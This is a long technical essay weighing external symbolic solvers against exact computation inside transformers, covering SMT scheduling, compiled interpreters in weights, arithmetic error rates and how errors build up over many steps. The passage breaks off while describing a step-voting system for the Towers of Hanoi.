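# The case for keeping external symbolic solvers: reliability, cost and auditability

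## External solvers and the case for keeping them

An external solver is a conventional program that runs outside a neural network and computes exact answers by fixed rules. Examples include code interpreters, computer algebra systems, planners and the logic engines that engineers use to verify chips and software. Language models now routinely call such programs for arithmetic, logic and search. Neural networks can also do a growing share of this work themselves, and some researchers want them to do much more of it. The case for keeping external solvers is that they make fewer errors, cost less and give answers that others can check.

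The network in this comparison is usually a large language model, which generates text by predicting one token after another from patterns in its training data. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. AI companies often charge by the token, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US congressional commission's guide for lawmakers. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how strongly each input affects the output. Training normally sets them through small adjustments over huge amounts of text, so a person can't read the source code to find the rule the network follows when it adds two numbers.

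Internal computation is whatever the model works out without calling another program. Some of it happens in the network's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it produces a token. The rest happens in written reasoning, the text that the model writes on its way to an answer, which researchers often call chain of thought.

### One schedule, solved twice

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) introduces solvers with a small scheduling problem, which Weber reused in a lecture (*Satisfiability Modulo Theories and the SMT Competition*, 2017). A workshop has to finish three jobs within eight hours. Each job goes through machine 1 and then machine 2, each machine handles one job at a time, and each task runs without interruption.

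| | Hours on machine 1 | Hours on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Job 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Job 3 | 2 | 3 |

A model that relies on written reasoning might reason that machine 1 has 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 hours of work and that the last job to leave it still needs at least an hour on machine 2, so the minimum is eight hours. Job 3 should go first because it has the long second task. It uses machine 1 from hour 0 to 2 and machine 2 from hour 2 to 5. Job 2 then uses machine 1 from hour 2 to 5 and machine 2 from hour 5 to 6. Job 1 uses machine 1 from hour 5 to 7 and machine 2 from hour 7 to 8, when all the work is finished.

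That is correct, and a current model would very likely get it right. But the answer is reliable only if every line before it is correct. Suppose the text had taken the jobs in numerical order. Job 3 would then reach machine 2 at hour 7 and finish at hour 10, two hours late. If one wrong token at that point also changed job 3's second task from three hours to one, the text would end at hour 8 and look as convincing as the correct version.

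The alternative is for the model to do no scheduling at all. It names six unknowns, the start times of the six tasks, and writes down what has to hold. Each job's first task starts at hour 0 or later, its second task starts no earlier than the first one ends, and the second task ends by hour 8. For every pair of jobs on each machine, one job ends before the other starts. That comes to nine inequalities and six either-or statements, and the model sends them to an SMT solver. (A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT solver, short for "satisfiability modulo theories", does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic and the like.)

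The solver picks one option in an either-or statement, works out what follows and moves on to the next statement. When its choices contradict each other, it backs up and tries another option. Suppose it has put job 1 before job 2 and job 2 before job 3 on machine 1. Job 3 then cannot start on machine 2 before hour 7, but the eight-hour limit requires it to start there by hour 5. De Moura and Bjørner use this conflict as an example. The solver treats the inequalities as a graph and finds a loop whose weights add up to −2, which is the two-hour shortfall. It can then rule out every schedule with that ordering at once.

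Weber's solution starts the jobs on machine 1 in the order 3, 2, 1, as the written reasoning did. Its only oddity is that job 3 waits an hour needlessly before moving to machine 2, a delay that no constraint forbade. A solver solves the problem as written, which is a strength only if the problem is stated correctly.

A model uses an external solver through a tool call. The model writes its request in an agreed format. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how generation then pauses while other software runs the request and inserts the result into the text, after which the model continues. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026) shows a real session in which a user wanted the shortest tour of Austria's nine province capitals, starting in Vienna. The model wrote the constraints, and the solver returned a 1,564 km route with confirmation that no shorter one exists.

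Such combinations are usually called "neurosymbolic". Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, apply the term only where the model produces something like a program, a query or a set of constraints, which explicit rules then execute or check. A tool call alone does not qualify, since a model that looks up a web page, for example, is using a tool but not a solver.

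### What a solver can guarantee

A solver is sound if it never gives or accepts a wrong answer. For example, a sound solver never returns a schedule that breaks a constraint, and never reports that no schedule exists when one does. A solver is complete if it always finds an answer when one exists, given enough time and memory. A solver can have either property without the other. A program that never answers, for instance, is sound but not complete.

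A certificate is extra output that lets a simpler program confirm that an answer is right. In the workshop example, the schedule is its own certificate, since anyone can check the six start times against the fifteen constraints. If the limit were seven hours, the right answer would be that no schedule exists, and the certificate would have to be a proof. The remark above about machine 1's seven hours of work is a short example of such a proof. A proof checker confirms each step of a formal proof, and its small trusted core is called the kernel.

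Formalisation is the translation of a question from ordinary language into the exact language that a solver or proof checker accepts. Szeider treats it as the first barrier to using solvers. Almost no one who can describe a fair timetable in words can also write the constraints that define "fair". Later steps do not correct mistakes made in formalisation. If the model omits the constraint that a machine handles one job at a time, a sound solver can return a schedule that satisfies every stated constraint but that the workshop cannot run.

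The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a checked answer to be right. A good certificate removes the solver from the trusted base, because the checker will reject a wrong answer from a faulty solver. The checker and the formalisation remain in it. In the most rigorous scheme that *Grading the Graders* (2026) surveys, a kernel checks the proofs, but the language model still writes the statements being proved. The same paper describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its unit tests but was useless in practice, because the model being tested gave it the wrong subproblems.

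### The argument and its premises

One form of the argument holds that external solvers would remain preferable for exact computation even if neural networks could absorb it. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, comes close to saying this in *LMs as Parts of Systems*, which argues that models with tools are orders of magnitude cheaper and faster than models alone "even in the case where they can do the same things". In Brooker's deliberately trivial example, a model writes a two-line Python function that counts the letter r in a word. A better model could count the letters itself, but Brooker estimates that this would cost about a million times as much per word.

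The case for external solvers should hold even if networks can compute exactly. The claim that they cannot needs a fresh defence with every new model, and it is already false in general. Tzamos and colleagues at Percepta have built a compiled transformer, which is a transformer (the network design behind language models) whose weights people set directly so that it runs programs exactly.

Three premises support the conditional claim, and different evidence bears on each.

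The case for external solvers assumes that a solver's error rate is near zero, while a network has some chance of error at each step of a longer computation. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Chen, 2026) reports a small test of a system running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The system sorted 100 mathematics and logic questions, sending the structured ones to exact programs and only the word problems to a small language model. It got 98.3% right. An agent that had the same solvers but let the model handle the tool calls got 58.7%. The solvers alone therefore don't explain the gain, a good part of which came from not leaving a weak model to decide when to use them.

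A trained network that matched a solver on unfamiliar problems would count against the error premise. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would regard their thesis as refuted if a purely neural system violated the constraints in fewer than 1% of cases on a test that was fixed in advance and differed from its training data. This threshold is generous to the network, since a 1% failure rate is not close to zero. The criterion also excludes networks with the constraints built into their design, so even an exact compiled transformer could not refute the thesis.

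There is some small-scale evidence of this kind. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), a transformer trained on records of running programs scored 100% at predicting the next step of programs in a small language called MicroPy. Claude Opus 4.7 did not match that score, even with the language's source code and a simulator it had written itself. Frequent mistakes in formalisation would also weaken the premise, because a perfect solver gains nothing if models misstate problems as often as they would have miscalculated them.

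The cost premise is that a conventional program performs exact computation with far less time, energy and money than a network. Chen's router answered structured questions in 1 to 11 milliseconds, ran 8.8 times faster than Program-of-Thought and used 2.8 times less energy. Those figures come from a configuration that allowed the model 30 tokens of reasoning, whereas the 98.3% accuracy came from one that allowed 512. In Program-of-Thought, the model writes a program for an interpreter to run, so the comparison is between two ways of using external programs, and much of Chen's saving came from not calling the model at all.

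An external solver doesn't save work when stating the problem takes more work than solving it directly. *SokoBench* (2026) had reasoning models solve a box-pushing puzzle alone and also write it up for an external planner, and the pipeline with the planner was considerably slower. Szeider's constraint-writing agent solved all 101 problems in a benchmark, but it needed about 52 seconds per problem and had to read some 37,000 tokens. The solver may also be less efficient for the workshop schedule, since writing the fifteen constraints probably takes more tokens than finding the schedule directly. A solver may run in microseconds, but the comparison has to include the whole process from question to answer.

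The checking premise is that an external solver can give its answer in a form that others can confirm. Tzamos argues that tool use is in fact the opaque option, because the model hands over control and receives only a result, while a program that runs inside the transformer leaves every intermediate step in the text. If these traces proved as easy to check as a solver's certificates, the premise would no longer be a reason to keep external solvers.

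The six start times are equally easy to check whether a solver found them or a model wrote them out, so for problems like this one the premise is a reason to keep an external checker rather than a solver. The case for a solver is stronger when the answer is that no schedule exists or that no shorter tour exists, because that answer needs a proof. Even then, a network could in principle write the proof and leave only the checking to another program.

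How much each premise matters depends on how reliable a network the "even if" concedes. Kong and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, a network that satisfies the constraints 99.99% of the time. That network would still get one answer in ten thousand wrong, with nothing to show which one. If we instead assume a network that makes no errors, the error premise no longer applies, and the case rests on cost and checking alone.

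### Who argues what

Much of the argument for external components comes from researchers in automated planning, the field that studies how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal. The best known is Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models suggest candidate plans and sound external verifiers decide which to accept. Kambhampati was still lecturing on verifiers in July 2026, when he presented *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* at an ICML workshop. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) acknowledges that writing a sound verifier is not feasible for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge.

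In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) regard plans that come straight from a model as inherently unsound and incomplete. They favour having the model write a symbolic solver that then does the planning for a family of problems. Kong and colleagues extend the case beyond planning, but only to problems with hard constraints that can be specified, where checking a solution takes little computation relative to finding one and violations have serious consequences.

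The best reason to keep external solvers is that they can check whether a particular answer satisfies the constraints as written. A user needs to know whether the one answer they have is right, and improving the network's average accuracy over many answers doesn't establish that.

Percepta wants to run the computation inside the network instead. Its best reason is that a model that can run a program itself never has to stop, send the work to an external solver and continue from a result without the steps that produced it. One system would then combine exact algorithms with learned abilities, and engineers could add new algorithms to it much as they add modules to software.

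Others on this side appeal to history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building human knowledge into AI helps at first and then stalls, while general methods that exploit growing computing power win in the end. Sutton later said the same of hybrids, telling Nature in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake" (the article also ran in Scientific American as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*). For years many in the field went further. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, recalls a general belief that scale would eventually make any work outside the base network obsolete, but does not share it.

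It is doubtful that the essay counts against solvers. It names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a SAT solver works by search. Brooker makes this point about the core algorithms, while granting that the rules of thumb that guide them may encode some human ideas about thinking. Only a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, gives a clear reason to drop the solver. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes this from a "soft" reading, that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods built on computation.

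Opinion in the field leans towards hybrids, at least on a related question. When the AAAI asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no, Scientific American reports. But that question is about general intelligence, and someone could answer it either way and still want a separate program for tasks such as scheduling. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* draws a similar distinction. It concedes that a model with tools could trivially answer the arithmetic and logic questions in its tests by calling Python or a solver, but treats whether a network can learn to execute programs at all as a separate question.

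## Running exact programs inside a transformer

Compiled transformers, whose weights people set directly, show that a transformer can hold an exact program. Whether a transformer can learn one is a separate question.

A transformer layer has two parts, one that fetches information and one that calculates with it, much as an ordinary computer does. The attention part fetches information from other positions in the input. Each position has a key, which works like an address label, and a value, which is the content stored there. To fetch information for a position, the network scores that position's query against every key by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. It returns a blend of the values in which higher scores count for more. The feed-forward part then calculates with the result.

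### A computer with one instruction

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) arranges a transformer's parts so that each pass through the network executes one instruction. A loop feeds the output back in as the next input. The input contains the program, the memory and a scratchpad for work in progress, and every location has a binary address written in +1s and −1s. Two addresses score highest when they match. With three digits, a match scores 3 and a single wrong digit lowers the score to 1, so a query that contains an address picks out the right location.

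The scratchpad holds a program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. One attention head copies that instruction into the scratchpad. Other heads fetch the two numbers that the instruction refers to, feed-forward layers subtract one number from the other, and another head writes the result to memory. If the result is zero or less, the network sets the program counter to an address given in the instruction. Otherwise, it adds one to the counter.

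The single instruction SUBLEQ is enough to write any program. The networks that Giannou and colleagues built, including a calculator and a small linear algebra library, have at most 13 layers however long the program is. But programs made of such simple instructions need many of them, and even addition takes at least two subtractions.

### Percepta's construction

Tzamos and colleagues at Percepta wanted a practical machine, so they put a WebAssembly interpreter into the weights of a standard transformer with seven layers. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction set, and compilers can translate languages such as C into it. The transformer represents each token by 36 numbers, split among 18 heads of two numbers each.

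To add 3 and 5, the network receives a program with four instructions: put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add, and output the result. (The stack is a pile of numbers that instructions work on from the top.) The network then writes out what each instruction does, using at most five tokens per instruction. For the addition, it writes four tokens for the four bytes of the number 8, then a fifth recording that the stack is now one item shorter.

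A transformer can't edit what it has already written, so it has to work out the current state from the history. To find the height of a stack, one attention head gives every past token the same key, so attention returns a plain average of the recorded changes in height. Multiplying this average by the number of tokens gives the sum of the changes, which is the current height. After changes of +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3, and multiplying by three gives a height of 1, meaning one number is left on the stack.

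Reading memory requires a lookup by address. Percepta's method gives address *j* the key (2*j*, −*j*²) and uses the query (*i*, 1) to read address *i*. Suppose four addresses hold the values 7, 4, 9 and 2, and the program needs the value at address 3.

| Address | Stored value | Key | Score for the query (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 2 | 4 | (4, −4) | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 3 | 9 | (6, −9) | 18 − 9 = 9 |
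| 4 | 2 | (8, −16) | 24 − 16 = 8 |

A lookup for address 3 always gives address 3 the highest score, because the score equals *i*² − (*i* − *j*)², where *i* is the address being looked up and *j* is the key's address. This is largest when *j* equals *i*. Without the minus sign in the key, the highest address would always get the highest score.

Ordinary attention blends all the values, even when one has the highest score, so with these scores it would return about 6.5 instead of 9. Multiplying all the scores by 10 first brings the result to 8.9995. Giannou and colleagues rely on this effect and prove that scaling up the scores can make the error of a read arbitrarily small. Percepta's construction takes only the value with the highest score, a rule known as hard-max attention, and gets exactly 9.

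The lookup has to handle overwritten values and rounding errors. If a program writes 9 to address 3 and later overwrites it with 5, both entries have the same key. Averaging them would give 7 instead of 5, so the lookup also has to rank the newer entry higher. Rounding becomes a problem because the winning score grows with the square of the address while its lead stays at 1, and standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can't reliably represent a difference of 1 beyond 4,096 squared. Memories with addresses beyond about 4,096 therefore need more precise numbers or a different encoding.

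The two-number keys also make lookups fast. Ordinary attention scores every earlier token, so each step takes longer than the last. Each two-number key is a point on a plane, and Percepta's keys all lie on a parabola. The highest-scoring key is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the points, and known algorithms can find it without scoring every key. The work grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a lookup among a million entries takes a few dozen comparisons at most.

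### Compiled or trained?

Percepta's post doesn't make clear whether the company trained this network. It says that the model "learns" an interpreter, but it also mentions "compilation machinery" for generating the weights and describes no training data or procedure. Percepta's code largely settles the question. *mlx-transformer-vm*, a port of that code to another framework, lists "analytical weight construction" among the original components it has yet to reproduce, which means that formulas produce the weights. Percepta's network is therefore a compiled transformer, and its reported 100% accuracy on hard Sudokus isn't evidence that training can produce such a machine.

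Percepta's method can be reproduced without unpublished details. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on austegard.com, describes how a software architect with no background in machine learning research had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rebuild the design from the blog post alone. The rebuild took a day and a half and had 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters. Its output matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program.

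The rebuild also corrected part of the explanation. The search is fast because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, as they do in the table (5, 8, 9, 8), so a program can close in on the peak from both sides. With 50,000 entries, this was 35 times faster than scoring them all. The convex hull doesn't narrow the search, because every point on a parabola lies on the boundary of the hull.

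*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the looped design, fitting 22 instructions into eight layers. Formulas again set all the weights, 99.9% of which are zero. Loom uses ordinary blended attention, which introduces small errors, so its last layer rounds the stored values back to exactly +1 or −1 after every instruction. All 22 instructions depend on a subtraction step, for which Turkcan gives a proof and tests all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs. The complete machine passed 111 tests.

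Loom is exact only under certain conditions. One of its instructions finds the address where a given value is stored. If two cells hold that value, attention blends their addresses into an invalid one, and the compiler doesn't check for this. Programs compiled into weights can have bugs, like any other software.

### How much slower it is

Percepta reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, or roughly 6,000 to 30,000 instructions per second at one to five tokens per instruction. The post doesn't include native timings for the same programs, but one core of a modern processor executes at least a billion simple instructions per second. By this rough comparison, native execution should be tens of thousands of times faster, and quite possibly more than a hundred thousand times.

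Percepta's main demonstration is a famously difficult Sudoku by Arto Inkala, which its transformer solves in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, the transformer can generate about 5.4 million tokens in that time, and so execute at most about 5.4 million instructions. A processor would execute that many in around five milliseconds.

The gap is this large because the network does a lot of arithmetic to produce each token. The code in Percepta's post defines about 63,500 weights, not counting the vocabulary tables. If the network uses each weight once per token, an addition that a processor does in one step takes more than 300,000 multiplications.

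Loom is slower still, at about 10 milliseconds per instruction on a high-end graphics card. It can run a game of Snake, but each move takes about 84 instructions, or close to a second. A simple 3D shooter needs around 500 instructions per update, or about five seconds. Turkcan wrote a plain interpreter that runs the same compiled programs without the transformer. Its results were identical to the transformer's on every program tested, and Turkcan recommends it as the fast mode for interactive use.

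oaustegard's code page, *llm-as-computer*, documents a later and larger version of the rebuild and reports 67 to 126 million steps per second, which seems to contradict all this. At that rate, a step takes about 10 nanoseconds, or roughly 30 processor clock cycles. A full pass through a transformer is hard to fit into that time, so the program probably computes the same results by a shorter route. Engineers can speed up a compiled transformer a lot by skipping the zero weights and replacing attention with direct lookups, but each change makes it more like the conventional interpreter it was meant to replace.

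Theoretical work from later in 2026 puts limits on the overhead. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on Turing machines, which have to move along a tape to reach a memory cell. That can square the number of steps, turning a million into a trillion. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this slowdown. It proves that suitable weights exist for a transformer to run programs using a number of tokens per instruction proportional to *w*², where *w* is the number of bits in a memory address or number. A million-step program needs a *w* of about 20, so it takes a few hundred million tokens, give or take a constant factor. Programs without multiplication or division need only about *w* tokens per instruction, which is the minimum if the model has to write its results out in a fixed alphabet.

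Those figures count tokens, and each token takes computation. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, studied a stricter kind of attention that returns the newest value whose key matches the query exactly, or zero if there is none. When an ordinary computer runs such a transformer, the computation per token doesn't depend on how much text came before, but it does grow in proportion to the number of weights. Brösamle's construction stores the program in the weights, so a longer program adds computation to every token, including those that don't involve the added lines, whereas a conventional computer does work only for the instructions it executes.

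Percepta's interpreter reads its program from the prompt, so it avoids this extra computation. But Tzamos also proposes compiling programs directly into the weights, which would bring the extra computation back unless the network could skip unused weights.

### What computing inside the network would gain

The time a model saves by not calling an external program depends on the length of the computation. If a tool call takes a tenth of a second in total, Percepta's transformer can execute between 600 and 3,000 instructions in the same time, so it may well finish a short sum first. The external solver is much faster on a serious search problem, where the delay from the call hardly matters.

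Percepta has published a network that runs programs but hasn't shown a language model with this interpreter inside it. The post lists combining the network with a general model as a possible next step.

A more ambitious hope is to train a model through the computation. When a model calls an external program, training gets no direct signal about how a slightly different request would have changed the result. The austegard.com post argues that compiling the program into the model's weights would solve this, because engineers could then train every step end to end as part of one network.

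But exact lookups make training harder. Training works by estimating how a small change in each number would affect the final error. In the example above, changing the query from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1) still selects address 3 and returns 9, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the query. Brösamle had to train with a softened, blended version of the lookup and gradually harden it. The largest language models built this way, with up to 834 million parameters, predicted text only about as well as ordinary transformers a little over half their size. Exact lookups therefore seem to make a model worse at predicting text for now, but Brösamle considers the training method a first attempt, so the gap may shrink.

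A compiled interpreter is also still a symbolic program, however fast it runs, because people wrote its rules and a compiler turned them into weights. Percepta promises that the transformer will execute the compiled Sudoku solver correctly if the solver itself is correct, which is the same guarantee any sound interpreter offers. The construction therefore uses explicit rules for exact work, as advocates of external solvers recommend, and differs from their approach only in where those rules run.

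The "even if" condition in their argument therefore holds for a compiled transformer. The cost premise also holds, since the external solver costs less by a factor of tens of thousands. Formalising a problem remains as hard as before.

### When the network has to learn the rules

None of this applies to the arithmetic that a language model learns in training. No one chose those weights to implement a known procedure, so no construction guarantees the result.

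The austegard.com rebuild used both compiled and trained weights. On the same kind of task, the trained version produced at most 39 perfect traces out of 50. It had learned to fetch both numbers from the stack every time and to recognise when to add them, but it couldn't add them reliably. The errors disappeared when the project went back to compiled weights.

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* describes a much more successful attempt, the one that used MicroPy. Its network has 59.5 million parameters and was trained on programs that ran for at most 128 steps. It then executed programs of up to 7,552 steps without a mistake, including multiplication and small logic puzzles. It probably succeeded where the rebuild failed partly because MicroPy has no built-in arithmetic. Programs add numbers bit by bit, using only lookups and simple replacements, and the rebuild's trained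 network had also learned lookups well.

The network relied on a fixed external rule to delete finished work from the text after each step and prepare the next input, which kept the input under 4,096 tokens. The logic puzzles also had only two to four variables.

The paper includes the caveat that its results don't establish correctness for programs of arbitrary length. The tests covered about 225,000 steps with no errors. If these steps were a random sample of those the network might have to run, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 75,000 (at 95% confidence). More testing could lower that bound but never bring it to zero, although a proof about the weights can do so for a compiled transformer.

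## How errors build up in long computations

An error rate of one in 75,000 hardly matters for a single step, but it does matter in a long computation, where each step uses the results of earlier ones.

Suppose a computation has *n* steps, and each step independently goes wrong with probability *p*. All *n* steps then succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a single wrong step spoils the result, this is also the chance that the final answer is right.

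| Per-step error rate | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

A long computation that averages one error has about a 37% chance of containing none. For a million steps to have a 99% chance of containing no errors, the error rate per step has to be about one in 100 million.

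Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument against language models in 2023. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), he concluded that models that write one token after another are doomed on long outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps that a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by *p*, the error rate per step. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks small on a short test, but it raises that number from 69 steps to 693.

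### Adding two numbers

Long addition is a good test of the formula because everyone agrees on its steps. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave each model 10,000 random additions, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code, and Gemma 3 27B. The prompt told the model to write only the sum. The grading was lenient, ignoring commas and accepting a correct number anywhere in the response.

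As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except the one that could run code, which also made some errors. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 or 10, and the model either carries a 1 into the next column when it shouldn't or fails to carry one when it should. In 27 + 33, the units add up to 10, so a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 5 instead of 6. Language models easily make this mistake because they write the answer from left to right, so they have to choose each digit before writing the columns that determine the carry. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways, as if it were adding 43,210 and 1,234 instead of 4,321 and 1,234.

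Carrying errors and misaligned numbers together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 77.5% of GPT-4o's, 62.9% of GPT-5's, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma's. Opus 4.1 mostly made carrying errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

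The carry errors fit the formula well. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first error. If a model has the same chance of error at every close carry, regardless of what happened at the others, these counts should follow a particular curve. They often did, most closely for Gemma. The main exception was that several models were less likely to make an error at the last close carry.

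Misalignment errors are much less random. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was significantly more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three, leaving no digits over. GPT-4o and Opus 4.1, which also appear to read digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models read digits one at a time and usually shifted a number by one place. Tokenization, the splitting of text into the units a model reads, therefore seems to influence these errors, although models that read single digits made more of them overall.

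Multiplication errors can have a pattern too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small models on nearly 17,000 products. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. Small Llama and Gemma models showed no such effect.

### Newer models with room to reason

Models have improved a lot since then, especially when they can write out their working. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, most of them with reasoning at a high setting and up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The test had 20 sums at each of five lengths and 20 products at each of six.

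| Correct answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Sums of 300 digits | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sums of 1,000 digits | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Products of 2 to 20 digits | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

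The four models in the table multiplied 20-digit numbers without a mistake, which is perhaps the more striking result. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) reports that the accuracy of models from several companies often approached zero at a level of difficulty that multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros is enough to reach.

They still make errors, however. If each column of a sum counts as one step, GPT-6.1 Sol made roughly one fatal error per 10,000 steps (three wrong sums over 28,800 columns), and Opus 5.5 made roughly one per 7,000. At GPT-6.1 Sol's rate, a model would add two 10,000-digit numbers correctly about a third of the time. These are rough estimates from very few errors, and GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better at 1,000 digits than at 300.

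The errors GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 made are also hard to notice. Their wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as the correct ones, but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Many of the other models' failures were more obvious because the model ran out of tokens, as happened in 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 misses and 17 of DeepSeek's 18 on the longest sums.

### Does one mistake ruin the answer?

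The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that all steps matter equally and that no one corrects mistakes. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

Assuming a constant error rate can lead to overestimates of a model's accuracy over a long computation. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost never got the first turn wrong, yet fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

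One cause of the decline in accuracy was the model's own earlier mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the conversation, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models stayed accurate over longer conversations but were no less affected by earlier mistakes. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh. Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions.

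Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the second assumption. They argue that only a few tokens, around 9% in natural text, depend on distant context and determine whether an output stays correct. At a 1% error rate per token, 100 tokens have a 37% chance of all being correct. If only nine of them matter, the chance that those nine are correct is 91%. If the number of important tokens stops growing as the text gets longer, reliability stops falling.

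This is a good explanation of why language models can write coherent pages despite the formula, but it is still partly a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that no one has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. The explanation also helps least with exact computation, because every digit of a 1,000-digit sum has to be right, so the number of important steps grows as fast as the problem does.

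Self-correction is a stronger objection, because a model that reasons in writing can notice a mistake and go back. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning. Every model tested recovered from some of them, including models that developers had not advertised as self-correcting.

A model may recover more easily from planted errors than from its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions that contained deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. On Sudoku, one model learned to flag 94% of the planted mistakes, but it flagged only 8% of the mistakes made by a counterpart trained on solutions without planted errors. Wu and colleagues think this gap explains why reinforcement learning,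 which trains a model on its own attempts, has worked better.

Some evidence also suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their errors without outside help 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that stronger models no longer make the shallow errors that are easy to fix.

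Self-correction lowers the error rate, but the remaining errors still accumulate according to much the same formula. If a model catches and fixes nine errors in ten, a rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in 100,000, and the model can carry out a computation ten times as long with the same reliability. The models in Mohsenvand's test gave wrong sums even after whatever checking they did while reasoning.

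### Voting on every step

Another way to lower the error rate is to run each step several times and take a majority vote. If errors are independent, a majority of three votes is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. That still leaves only a 5% chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error, so long tasks need more votes.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, called a language model separately for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current positions, and the model returned the next move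 and the resulting positions. MAKER repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

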